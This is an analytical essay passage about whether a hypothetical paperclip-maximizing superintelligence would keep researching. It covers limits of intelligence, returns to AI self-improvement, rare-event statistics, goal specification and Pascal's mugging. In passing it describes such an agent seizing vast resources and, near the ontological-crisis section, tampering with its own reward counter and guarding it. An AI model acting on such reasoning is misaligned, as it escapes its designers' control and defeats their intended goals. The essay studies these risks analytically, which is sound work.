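Hutter uses noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) to show that intelligence can have an upper limit. A child can learn to play the game perfectly, which guarantees at least a draw. In a world that contained only this game, nobody could behave more intelligently than a perfect player, however fast their computer was. More intelligence can therefore stop helping with a task long before an agent reaches any limit on intelligence itself.

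Chess has a perfect strategy, but finding it would take far more computing power than anyone has. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. A player can keep improving at both games without reaching perfection.

Hutter applies the same reasoning to intelligence in general. He and Shane Legg defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measured it on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI, the ideal agent described earlier, has the highest possible score, but no computer can run it, so real agents can only approach that score. Hutter doubts that humans are already close to it, but says he can't rule it out.

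How large further progress looks depends on the scale used to measure it. If a chess program's intelligence *I* approaches 1, then 1/(1 − *I*) goes to infinity, even though the program's play hardly changes. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer that raises its yield from 99 to 99.9 percent wastes only a tenth as much matter, but the number of paperclips, which is all it values, rises by only about 0.9 percent.

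Making paperclips is really many tasks, and some are much more like noughts and crosses than others.

| Part of the task | What more intelligence adds |
|---|---|
| Bending iron into paperclips and counting them | Almost nothing once the method works |
| Choosing a route between stars | Little, because good routes are easy to find |
| Designing a fusion plant | A lot at first, but never more than the gap to a perfect yield |
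| Predicting eruptions on a star | A little, for rapidly increasing effort |
| Discovering new physics | Better ideas and experiments, but the agent still has to wait for results |
| Checking that an improved mind still wants paperclips | Possibly a lot, for as long as the agent keeps changing its mind's design |

Having a huge number of options doesn't necessarily make a task hard. A probe can make a round trip through 60 stars in about 10⁸⁰ orders. Yet mathematicians have found a route through 85,900 points and proved it is the shortest, and a route a few percent longer takes far less work to find. Once an agent has the shortest route, more intelligence can't help it find a shorter one.

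Eruptions are hard to predict because small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system. If they double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by only ten days. Even a perfect reasoner would soon have to choose between collecting vastly more data and building factories that survive eruptions it can't predict. The sturdier factories may take fewer resources.

New physics and engineering require experiments, which more intelligence may not speed up much. Epoch AI, a research institute, considers it quite plausible that automated AI research would produce systems far more capable than human experts. But it questions the claim that enough expert-level machines could build radically new technology within a few years, because a lack of skilled workers may not be the main obstacle. A maximizer has much longer than a few years, so slow experiments would delay its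 progress but not necessarily end it.

Modifying its own mind could remain difficult for the maximizer no matter how often it does so. An error might leave it wanting something other than paperclips, which would be a disaster by its current standards. As with other dangerous experiments, a gain of one part in a million justifies a risk of at most about one in a million. The maximizer could test an upgrade on isolated copies, but it would need about three million tests without an error to be 95 percent confident that the risk was that low, and the tests would have to resemble the situations the new mind would face. Proofs might work better than tests if the maximizer used only designs simple enough to prove things about. It could therefore stop improving its mind while much improvement was still possible.

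Rivals would change this calculation. Hutter suggests that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage might decide which of them survive. A maximizer with no rivals doesn't have this reason to seek a slight improvement.

### How far current AI is from the limits

Forethought also estimates how far AI is from effective physical limits. It measures progress in effective compute, which is the amount of computing adjusted for how efficiently software uses it.

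| Source of improvement | Room for growth |
|---|---|
| Better software | About 10¹²-fold |
| Better chips | About 10⁶-fold |
| More chips, powered by sunlight that reaches the Earth | About 10⁵-fold |
| More chips, powered by the Sun's whole output | A further 10⁹-fold |

Together these come to a factor of about 10³². The software estimate is the least certain. Forethought assumed that training OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-6 would take 100,000 times as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime of learning, and that better data and algorithms could improve on the brain by a factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰. That puts the total for software between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵, and Forethought uses the middle of the range. It adds that progress might slow well before reaching any physical limit.

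A maximizer might run out of uses for more computing before it reached these limits. Suppose its fusion plant initially turns 60 percent of each star into paperclips, and each tenfold increase in effective compute cuts the unconverted share by 90 percent. After 22 such increases, the next would gain less than one star's worth of paperclips, even with 10²² stars to convert. The agent would stop with ten of Forethought's 32 tenfold increases still available.

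If each increase instead closed only half the gap, the 33rd would still be worth about 470 billion stars. The agent would then reach the limits of computing when further increases would still be useful. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and the answer probably differs between parts of the task.

### What measurements of AI research can show

AI systems already do some of the research that improves AI, so economists can try to measure the returns. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether current progress could keep accelerating if people stopped adding researchers and computers. It could if the product of three quantities were greater than 1:

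- how much algorithms improve when research effort increases
- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests of AI systems. They estimate the first elasticity at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 if each extra point on the index is counted as multiplying capability by about 2.7. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

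One estimate of the actual figure comes from comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that using Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, which is well below 15 percent. The engineers' estimate is probably too high, so the true figure may be lower.

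Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not accelerating by itself yet, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger. They call the calculation very rough and say they have almost no direct evidence on how research effort responds to capability. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so older figures may be out of date.

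Their paper is about whether progress accelerates, not where it ends. In a note published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists explain that they want to forecast how capable AI will become and whether progress will speed up. But the paper does describe how limits on individual parts can interrupt progress. If a low-level program uses a chip at 50 percent of its possible efficiency, further research can at most double its speed. If training a model has two steps that use equal resources and AI can improve only one of them, the whole process can never become more than twice as efficient. Progress may therefore come in what the economists call "growth spurts".

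*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model that compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly research becomes harder. Increasing difficulty can end self-amplifying growth. Such growth can also begin before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, so speed is not a reliable sign of self-amplification.

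It is even less useful for estimating the ceiling. With the simple ceiling described earlier, growth falls 10 percent below its expected rate only when capability reaches a tenth of the maximum. An observer who could detect such a small shortfall would have little more than three doublings of capability left. The elasticities that Cunningham and colleagues estimate are far too uncertain to reveal a shortfall of that size.

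A ceiling could also slow growth much earlier. For example, the growth rate might fall steadily with each doubling and be half its original value when half the doublings were complete. But, as with computer chips, an observer couldn't tell whether a ceiling was near or research was just getting harder. Ord points out more generally that measuring returns over a limited range can't show whether growth will explode, because that depends on the whole curve, including parts nobody has reached.

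Measurements can at least show that a limit was higher than people might have assumed. In a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as quickly as possible, 82 improvements have made training 33 times as fast, according to The Decoder. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that each one percent gain took about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. The best possible method must therefore be at least 33 times as fast as the original, but these figures don't show how much faster training could become.

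A maximizer would also have difficulty telling whether its own intelligence had reached a limit, because nobody knows how to calculate the greatest possible intelligence from physics the way one can calculate how much iron a star could yield. But it could calculate the most that greater intelligence would add to its output. If its factories were already within a millionth of a perfect yield, even unlimited intelligence could add only about one paperclip per million from the same matter. With 10²² stars to convert, that gain would still equal the output of 10¹⁶ stars, so the agent would keep trying to become more intelligent unless it expected the attempts to fail or endanger its goal.

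## Would preparing for rare events keep research going?

Even an agent with a perfect yield could lose its factories to an accident it hadn't foreseen. It can calculate how many paperclips a star could supply, but not how many things could go wrong. Contingency research, which pays off only if some unlikely event occurs, therefore has no obvious limit. Jessica Taylor relied on this kind of research when she predicted that a paperclip maximizer's life would be full of interesting discoveries.

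### Taylor's argument in steps

Taylor stated her argument in a few lines. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent may one day face situations that it has never met before.
2. Some of what it can learn now would help it in those situations.
3. Those situations could affect a large part of everything it has.
4. Research into them now therefore produces more paperclips, on average, than it uses up.

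All three premises are plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow without numbers. The expected benefit of a project, as a fraction of the remaining stock, is

q × s × L

Here *q* is the chance that the event occurs, *L* is the fraction of the stock it would destroy, and *s* is the share of that loss that the research would prevent. Suppose an event has a one in a billion chance of occurring and would destroy a tenth of the stock, and research would prevent half the loss. If the agent has 10²² stars, the research is worth 500 billion stars, and by the allocation rule the agent should do it if it uses fewer stars than that.

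Taylor's second premise doesn't require the agent to guess the exact event, because it could study something similar. A method for repairing any damaged factory would help after every event that damages factories, so its benefit is the sum of *q* × *s* × *L* over all those events. The agent would probably start with broad projects like this, and each would leave less damage for narrower projects to prevent.

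### What could go wrong

Vacuum decay is the most extreme natural hazard that physicists have described. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a bubble of lower-energy space could form, expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy every atom in its path. The expected wait is far more than 10⁵⁰ years according to current calculations, though undiscovered particles could change that figure.

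For this event *L* is close to 1, but *s* is close to zero. The bubble would arrive almost as soon as any light from it, and nobody knows of a defense. It would still be useful for the agent to learn whether its own experiments might set off the decay. An accelerator tens of thousands of light-years long would produce collisions far more energetic than any known natural ones, so the agent couldn't assume that similar collisions had already happened in nature without setting off the decay.

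Unknown astrophysical events are a milder hazard. In 1967, American satellites watching for secret nuclear tests detected gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes from distant galaxies that astronomers had not been looking for. A maximizer would have many more chances to be surprised, because an event that strikes a given star once in 10²⁰ years would strike about a hundred of its 10²² stars every year. Most such events would damage only their surroundings, so it could learn from the first few and protect the rest of its stars.

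Faults shared by identical machines are harder to learn from, because all the machines can fail together. In 2015 engineers reported that a Boeing 787 could lose all its alternating-current power if the control units for its generators ran for 248 days without a restart. A counter in each unit would overflow, probably because it counted hundredths of a second and could go no higher than 2³¹. The plane had four of these units, but all four would fail at once if the crew had switched them on together. A 64-bit version of the counter would take about 2.9 billion years to overflow, and by then a maximizer could have copied the fault into tens of millions of galaxies.

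Rival civilizations would be a different danger, since they could study the agent's defenses and adapt to them. Copies of the agent whose goals had drifted would be similar, but would start with all the agent's knowledge.

### How many dangers are worth studying?

Suppose the agent ranks every contingency project it can think of by expected benefit, including projects for exploiting a rare windfall. The best project is worth 10⁻³ of the remaining stock, and each project uses 10⁻²² of it, or one star out of 10²². The agent works down the list until the next project would use more than it is worth.

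| How benefits fall along the list | Projects worth doing | Research share | Total benefit, as a share of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| As e⁻ⁿ | 44 | 4 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.16 percent |
| As 1/n² | 3.2 billion | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.16 percent |
| As 1/n^1.5 | 4.6 trillion | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.26 percent |
| As 1/n | 10¹⁹ | 0.1 percent | 4.4 percent |

If benefits fall exponentially, each project is worth about 37% as much as the one before, and the agent soon reaches projects that aren't worth a star's resources. If benefits fall as 1/n², the list has a thick tail of projects that are unlikely to help but still worth doing. The agent then does about 70 million times as many projects, but research still takes less than a trillionth of its resources.

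With the 1/n² tail, the first 44 projects bring almost 99 percent of the total benefit. The other three billion or so add little to that total, but they are still worth doing because they use about three billion stars and save about 2 × 10¹⁷.

The research share could be large if the agent faced a vast number of almost equally important hazards. For example, 10²¹ projects that each used one star and saved two would use a tenth of the stock and save a fifth of it. Taylor's argument doesn't rule this out. But hazards usually differ greatly in frequency and severity, and broad projects would tend to deal with many similar ones at once.

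### Estimating the chance of something new

To rank its projects, the agent needs a value of *q* even for events that have never happened. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule of succession for such cases. If an event has occurred in *n* out of *N* trials, the chance that it will occur in the next trial is

(n + 1) / (N + 2)

Under this rule, an event that hasn't occurred in a billion years has about a one in a billion chance of occurring next year, a 1 percent chance in the next ten million years, and a 50 percent chance in the next billion. An agent with most of its life ahead therefore can't dismiss a danger just because the danger hasn't occurred yet, though an agent near the end of its work often can.

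The rule fails when the agent applies it to everything it can imagine. If it thought of a million unrelated disasters, it would expect half a million of them to happen in the next billion years. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Zabell, 1992) gives Laplace's version for several possible outcomes as (nⱼ + 1)/(N + t), where *N* is the number of observations, *t* is the number of kinds of outcome on the list, and nⱼ is how often kind *j* has occurred. With a billion observations and a million listed kinds that have never occurred, the next observation has about a 0.1 percent chance of being one of them. But the agent could double this chance by splitting each imagined disaster into two.

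The linguist Geoffrey Sampson illustrates the problem with a count of 1,000 birds that includes 58 blackbirds and no nightingales. Adding one to the count for each of 30 species gives nightingales an estimated chance of 1 in 1,030. Sampson calls this "papering over the cracks" because the estimates can be wildly wrong.

Laplace's rules also give no probability to kinds that aren't on the list. In 1838 the mathematician Augustus De Morgan added a category for them, with a probability of 1/(N + t + 1). Zabell explains the rule with an urn that contains one black ball and *t* balls of different colors. Each ball drawn goes back with another of the same color, except the black ball, which goes back with a ball of an entirely new color. There is always just one black ball, so new colors become rarer as the urn fills, but they never stop appearing.

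An agent that followed this rule and started with no known kinds of event would expect to see about 28 kinds in its first trillion observations, but only about 0.7 more in its second trillion. Each further doubling of its total observations would also add about 0.7 new kinds on average, but would take twice as many observations as the doubling before.

### Counting what has happened only once

De Morgan's rule gives the same answer whether the agent's records contain ten kinds of event or ten million. A better method takes account of how varied the records are. During the Second World War, Alan Turing suggested one to I. J. Good, his statistical assistant. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, showed that the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is approximately

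n₁ / N

where n₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and *N* is the total number of observations. To see why, imagine removing each observation from the records in turn and asking whether it would have been new to someone who had seen only the others. It would have been new only if it was the single example of its kind.

The University of Pennsylvania's *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* presents the formula as a measure of how much probability to assign to things nobody has seen yet. If a maximizer had recorded a billion astrophysical events and 20 kinds had appeared only once, the next event would have about a 20 in a billion chance of being a new kind.

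How well this works depends on how quickly frequencies fall from common events to rare ones. The table compares two imaginary universes after a billion observed events. In one, each kind of event is half as common as the one before. In the other, the frequency of the *n*th kind is proportional to 1/n².

| Frequencies of events | Kinds seen | Kinds seen only once | Chance that the next event is new |
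|---|---|---|---|
| Halve each time | About 30 | One or two on average | About 1.4 in a billion |
| Fall as 1/n² | About 44,000 | About 22,000 | About 22 in a million |

Good notes that the estimate becomes more reliable as n₁ increases. In the thick-tailed universe it would typically be accurate to about 1 percent, because the agent has thousands of one-off events to count. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, 2018) shows that for tails of this kind, essentially no method approaches the true value faster as the records grow. In the thin-tailed universe, n₁ stays around one or two however long the agent watches, and when it sometimes falls to zero, the formula puts the chance of anything new at zero.

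Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no other formula would solve this problem in every universe. They constructed pairs of universes that can produce exactly the same records, although something new is 40 percent more likely in one than in the other. An agent that sees such records can't tell which universe it is in, so it needs some assumption about the tail, which might come from physics.

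A 40 percent error would hardly matter to the maximizer, since it would lead to wrong decisions only about projects close to breaking even. An estimate of zero would be much worse, because the maximizer could then stop looking while dangers remained. It could avoid this by never letting its estimate fall below De Morgan's small probability. The statistician Dennis Lindley similarly advised people to leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese, because otherwise even astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could not persuade them.

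### When the records mislead

All these rules treat the past as a fair sample of the future, but a fault shared by every machine can break that assumption. Suppose 10²² machines contain the 64-bit counter and have all worked perfectly for 2.9 billion years. Laplace's rule estimates the risk of failure at about one in 3 × 10³¹ per machine-year, even though every machine is about to stop. To find the fault in time, the agent has to read the design or run a test machine with its clock set forward.

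Records are also a poor guide to events that would destroy whoever keeps them. An agent that has survived for a billion years will find no vacuum decay in its past, however common it is, because any decay that reached the agent would have destroyed it. The agent has to estimate the risk from theory instead.

The agent's theories may have gaps too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an example of evidence with several possible explanations. If children who play violent video games are more aggressive in the playground, the games may be the cause, or a third factor, such as bullying, may explain both. People can test a third factor once they have thought of it. But the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp* that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though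 these fitted the evidence just as well as the theories believed at the time.

The problem of unconceived alternatives is that scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which is reliable only if they have considered all the plausible ones. Stanford's critics reply that when a successful theory is replaced, its successor often keeps some of its content, such as the particles it describes or its mathematical structure. This reply is fairly reassuring for a paperclip maximizer, which needs correct predictions more than true theories. Engineers still use Newton's theory to guide spacecraft, and a replacement matters to them only where its predictions differ. Those differences are most likely to appear in unfamiliar conditions, the subject of contingency research.

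Unconceived alternatives also limit the formulas, because somebody has to decide what counts as a kind. Argon makes up nearly 1 percent of air, and chemists who analyzed air before the 1890s repeatedly collected it but recorded it as nitrogen. A Good-Turing estimate based on their records would not have revealed it. Lord Rayleigh found argon only because he noticed that nitrogen from air was about half a percent denser than nitrogen from chemical compounds, and refused to explain the difference away.

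The agent could estimate how many dangers it has missed by asking two isolated teams to list possible dangers. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations. If each team lists 100 dangers and only five appear on both lists, there are probably about 2,000 dangers of that kind in total (100 × 100 / 5). If 99 appear on both, the teams have probably found nearly all of them. But this assumes that the teams think independently, and two copies of the same mind could produce nearly identical lists while missing the same dangers.

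The method therefore works better if the agent builds minds that differ from each other. But a mind different enough to notice what the others missed might also want something other than paperclips. Stanford's problem gives the agent reason to suspect that it is doing too little research, but doesn't show which research it should do.

### Plans that wait on a shelf

Even where preparation is worthwhile, the research need not continue. Once the agent has worked out how to respond to an exploding star, it can store the plan and never research the problem again. It could complete all 3.2 billion projects in the 1/n² example in its first million years.

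Storing a plan takes very little matter. Bostrom points out that an agent might even discard part of its final goal if that part took up more storage than the small chance of needing it justified, but plans would rarely take up that much. At the density of DNA, a plan of ten trillion bits would weigh about a hundred-millionth of a gram. An average star within the agent's reach has enough matter for about 10³³ one-gram paperclips, so a plan that could save all of them would be worth storing there even if the chance of using it were only one in 10⁴¹.

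Plans can go out of date, though. Every new factory design brings new faults, and the agent has to check whether its old responses still work. It will have new contingencies to study as long as its conversion technology keeps changing. Once that technology stabilizes, much of this work ends, so the need to check designs can't keep contingency research going by itself.

Monitoring takes far less matter than research. One-tonne instruments at each of 10²² stars would together use less than twice the Earth's mass, about a hundred-thousandth of what a single project uses in the tail example. The agent could then leave research stopped until a reading didn't fit its predictions.

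The agent wouldn't have to respond to every oddity. Zabell describes a theorem by the mathematician J. F. C. Kingman about endless records in which the order of observations carries no information. In such a record, a new kind of event either never happens again or happens infinitely often. After one appearance, the agent can't tell which kind it has seen. If the event did little damage, the agent could wait for a second appearance before starting a major project.

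### When there is no time to restart

Waiting has a large advantage. If the agent studies a one in a billion event beforehand, it uses up a star for certain. If it waits, it will probably never have to use the star, but it risks losing whatever the event destroys before the research catches up. Call that loss *D*, measured in stars. For an unlikely event, research in advance is worthwhile if

q × D > c

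where *c* is the number of stars the research uses. This is a stricter test than Taylor's argument suggests, because only the damage done during the delay counts. The table applies it to three events, each with a one in a billion chance of occurring, and assumes that advance research would prevent all of that damage.

| Event | Stars lost before research catches up | Worth studying in advance if the research uses less than |
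|---|---|---|
| Slow wear that the agent can measure | 1,000 | A millionth of a star |
| Fault that spreads through one galaxy | 500 billion | 500 stars |
| Fault that permanently stops every machine at once | 10²² | 10 trillion stars |

A millionth of a star is still about a sixth of the Earth's mass, so the agent could do a little research even on slow wear. But most of its contingency research would concern sudden events and events that destroy the means of doing research. A fault that stopped the laboratories along with the factories would belong to both groups, as would any fault in the agent's reasoning that prevented it from noticing that something was wrong.

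Distance makes the problem worse. Radiation from an exploding star travels as fast as any signal about it, so the machines nearby get no warning. If they ask another galaxy for help, the reply may take millions of years. Each site therefore needs its own plans, spare parts and enough intelligence to use them.

General precautions can protect the agent from events it has never thought of. Suppose it uses one factory design everywhere and there is a 1 percent chance that a hidden fault will stop every factory for good. If it instead uses two designs with independent faults, each at half its stars, the faults still stop 1 percent of its factories on average. But the working half can repair the other half or take over its matter, so the agent loses everything only if both designs fail, a one in 10,000 chance. The second design would be well worth using even if it yielded one part in a million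 less.

Such precautions replace only some research. The agent still has to check that the two designs don't share a counter, and it won't look for one if it hasn't thought of counters. Searching for unknown dangers could therefore be the part of contingency research that lasts longest.

The value of another observation falls for two reasons. Under De Morgan's rule, the chance that it reveals something new falls as 1/N after *N* observations. Anything that takes *N* observations to find also probably occurs only about once in *N*, so preparing for it is worth correspondingly less. The benefit therefore falls as 1/N². If each observation used one star and the first were worth 10⁻³ of the stock, the agent would stop after about three billion observations. In the universe where frequencies fall as 1/n², new kinds turn up more often than under De Morgan's rule, so the benefit falls as 1/N^1.5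 and the search lasts for trillions of observations.

These figures may be too low, because a sudden, severe danger could be worth looking for even if it was very rare. They also count only dangers to the remaining stock. Yudkowsky's maximizer values every second that a paperclip lasts, so it would still have paperclips to protect after converting all its matter. Suppose paperclips would last 10¹⁵ years, but each year there is a one in 10¹⁵ chance that some event destroys them all. That risk would reduce the agent's expected paperclip-seconds by about 37 percent. Even a defense that used up a third of the agent's matter would therefore be worthwhile, if research could find one.

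If the agent found a defense, it would build it and watch over it. If many attempts failed, it would grow less confident that a defense existed and eventually give up. In both cases it would probably keep monitoring long after the research ended. The agent could turn a one-tonne instrument into a million paperclips, but an instrument that guards a star's worth of paperclips is worth more intact as long as it improves their expected survival by at least one part in 10²⁷.

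## Which goals would keep research going without end?

How long an agent keeps checking its work depends on the form of its goal and the dangers it faces. A paperclip maximizer weighs every test against the paperclips it could make with the same resources. An agent with a more modest goal may have nothing else to do with its resources, so it may test for much longer.

### Thirty-two paperclips

Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check that there are 32 and that each one meets the specifications. Each further round of tests brings much less benefit than the last, but Bostrom argues that the agent would keep testing, and keep acquiring resources for tests, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

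Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. It begins with a one-in-a-thousand chance of having made a mistake, and each test cuts that chance tenfold. After 20 tests, the chance is one in 10²³. Another test would add less than 10⁻²³ to the agent's expected utility, but it would still be the best use of a spare galaxy, because any other use would add nothing.

A maximizer with the same 32 paperclips would not run even the first test. If there is a one in a thousand chance that all 32 are defective, its expected loss is 0.032 paperclips, but a test that used up one gram of metal would use enough to make a whole paperclip. The maximizer values these 32 no more than any other paperclips, though it would test a design that it was about to copy 10³³ times.

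Bostrom's argument applies only if testing has "no relevant cost" to the agent, so it fails if each test lowers the agent's utility even slightly. If the loss is 10⁻¹² per test, perhaps because its designers gave the agent a slight dislike of effort, the agent stops after nine tests. Making the loss a trillion times smaller adds only 12 more. Tests could also lower utility if each had a small chance of damaging a paperclip without the agent noticing. Rounding could also end the testing, because 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ rounds to 1 when stored as a standard 64-bit number. A machine that stored its confidence that way would soon calculate no benefit from further tests.

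Without any such penalty, the modest agent might also need more new ideas than the maximizer. Recounting the same paperclips is only monitoring and can't reveal an error that affects every count. After enough recounts, nearly all the remaining doubt concerns errors of that kind, such as a flaw in the agent's cameras or memory. To reduce this doubt, the agent has to invent different tests, which may require new science. Bostrom mentions that a superintelligence might assign a significant probability to living in a computer simulation. No recount could rule that out, so an agent with no better use for its energy might investigate it until that energy ran out.

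### Digits and theorems

An agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would, like a paperclip maximizer, eventually run out of useful research. It would study computers and algorithms, but its algorithms have little room to improve. Known methods take roughly n × (log n)² steps to calculate *n* digits, and any method needs at least *n* steps to write them down. For 10⁴⁰ digits, better algorithms could therefore reduce the number of steps by at most a factor of about 18,000, ignoring constant factors. Once the agent can't improve its methods further, it can keep calculating new digits without any new ideas.

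An agent that simply wanted to prove as many theorems as possible could do so without creativity. It could prove that 1 + 1 = 2, that 1 + 2 = 3, and so on until it ran out of memory. A computer can also list every theorem of a formal system mechanically, by applying the rules to the axioms in every possible order.

The agent would need new ideas if it had to answer particular questions that no single method can answer, such as what the Busy Beaver numbers are. These numbers are defined using two-symbol Turing machines, a standard type of simple computer. When started with a blank tape, some of these machines run forever and others eventually stop. The *n*th Busy Beaver number is the largest number of steps taken by any machine with *n* internal states that stops. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and in 2024 an online collaboration proved that the fifth is 47,176,870.

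No program can calculate every busy beaver number, so an agent that wanted to know as many as possible would keep needing new methods. It would eventually need new axioms too, because standard set theory, if consistent, can't prove the value of the 745th. The agent might get stuck long before that, but it would have no reason to give up.

| Goal | What the agent does with a spare star once its methods are good | Does this need new ideas? |
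|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | Makes paperclips | No |
| Exactly 32 paperclips | Tests whether it has succeeded | Yes, once repeating old tests stops helping |
| As many digits of pi as possible | Calculates digits | No |
| As many theorems as possible | Lists easy theorems | No |
| As many Busy Beaver numbers as possible | Works on the next one | Yes, repeatedly |

If the laws of nature fit in a short program, an agent whose goal was to learn them would have less and less left to learn, so that goal would not keep its research going without end.

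### What counts as a paperclip?

An agent's designers must describe its goal in terms of some model of the world, and the agent may later replace that model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) calls the result an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent that learned classical physics wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal may no longer have a clear meaning, and it has to resolve this before it can plan.

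De Blanc proposes translating states of the new model into states of the old one and scoring them with the old goal. With a good translation, the agent can start in either model, translate a state into the other, predict the result of an action there, translate the result back, and get nearly the same answer as it would have without translating. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations.

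He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which it believes has four places and then learns has five. A simple search program matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It matched the new middle place with each of the two old middle places with a probability of about one half. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

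Other goals would translate less neatly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the same translation would give the new second place a score of 1 and the new middle place about 0.5.

Such borderline cases would matter a great deal to a paperclip maximizer. A gram of metal could make about 10¹⁹ loops of a thousand atoms each. If the translated goal counted each loop as a millionth of a paperclip, the loops would be worth ten trillion ordinary paperclips. Research into what the machine's goal means could then be worth more than any improvement to its factories.

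This research would probably end, though. De Blanc requires the translation to change almost nothing when two models are nearly the same, so new physics that barely altered the agent's predictions about metal would barely alter its goal. If "paperclip" means whatever the designers had in mind, the agent can study its records of them, but those records are finite, and it might run out of evidence and still have doubts. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and impractical for large models, so the calculations could take a long time.

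Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, as AIXI's reward does. De Blanc objects that the reading is only a proxy for what the designers want, and that the agent may manipulate it. An agent that wanted its paperclip counter to show the highest possible number could set the counter to that number and guard it. It would then be in the same position as the agent with 32 paperclips.

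### A tiny chance of a new universe

Even an ordinary maximizer might research forever if it saw a very small chance of a large enough payoff. Discoveries within this universe, such as a use for dark matter, could multiply its output perhaps 50-fold, but creating new universes might multiply it far more.

Physicists have studied whether a new universe could be created in a laboratory. The idea is to make a small bubble of "false vacuum", a high-energy state of empty space that expands extremely fast. *An Obstacle to Creating a Universe in the Laboratory* (Farhi and Guth, 1986) proves that a spherical bubble that grows beyond a critical size must have begun as a singularity, where the known laws of physics break down. The proof assumes a condition on energy that almost all theories of matter satisfy if quantum effects are ignored.

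With Jemal Guven, they then considered a way around the problem in *Is it possible to create a universe in the laboratory*. A smaller bubble needs no singularity, but it would normally reach a maximum size and collapse. Quantum effects might let it jump to a larger size and grow into a universe. Ansoldi and Guendelman (2006) describe at least two approaches that avoid the singularity in *Child Universes in the Laboratory*, but say the quantum jump is still unresolved. Linde also analyzes the possibility in *Hard Art of the Universe Creation* and warns that it may not be easy.

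The new universe would not take up space in ours. According to *From Black Holes to Baby Universes* (2018), the connection between the two would close as the new universe grew. The agent could not send probes afterward, so it would have to set starting conditions that led paperclips to form by themselves, and nobody knows whether it could.

The agent would also have to decide whether those paperclips counted. Yudkowsky defines the goal over "the lifetime of the universe", which doesn't clearly include a second universe, so the agent might face another ontological crisis.

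Suppose they do count, and the agent thinks it has a 10⁻³⁰ chance of finding a way to make 10⁴⁰ times as many paperclips. The expected yield is then ten billion times what it could make from all its stars. It should give up one percent of its matter for anything that raises the probability of success by more than 10⁻⁴².

### Muggers, devils and positronium

Bostrom (2009) shows in *Pascal's mugging* how strange this reasoning can become. A mugger with no weapon asks Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him, and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. Pascal thinks the mugger has a one in 10 quadrillion chance of telling the truth. The expected gain is nearly 100 happy days, so he hands over the wallet. The payoff is finite, so the problem doesn't depend on the mathematics of infinity.

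A singleton deciding whether to do more research can face a choice similar to Pascal's mugging. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor with $2,000 who can either save one life for certain or fund research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives. Expected value theory favors the research even if that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

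Wilkinson calls the general principle "fanaticism". Under this principle, for any certain gain and any probability above zero, some finite payoff is large enough to make a gamble at that probability better than the certain gain. He defends the principle, partly because the alternatives also have strange consequences.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) explains one of these with a story about a devil. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten times as many years but is 0.1 percent less likely to work, and then repeats the offer. Each exchange looks like an improvement. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹.

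Someone who wants to avoid this result must either refuse one of the exchanges, however large the potential gain, or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better. Beckstead and Thomas call refusing an exchange "timid" and accepting them all "reckless", and they find all the options unattractive.

The maximizer's utility is by definition linear in paperclips, so it is reckless and would exchange everything it had for the last ticket. Philosophers who reject fanaticism sometimes point out that a person lives only once and can't rely on long-run averages. Wilkinson replies that in ethics many people make many such choices, so some of the gambles will succeed. A singleton making one all-or-nothing gamble can't rely on that and will almost certainly end up with no paperclips, but it would still take the gamble because it cares only about the expected number.

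### Does repeated failure end the search?

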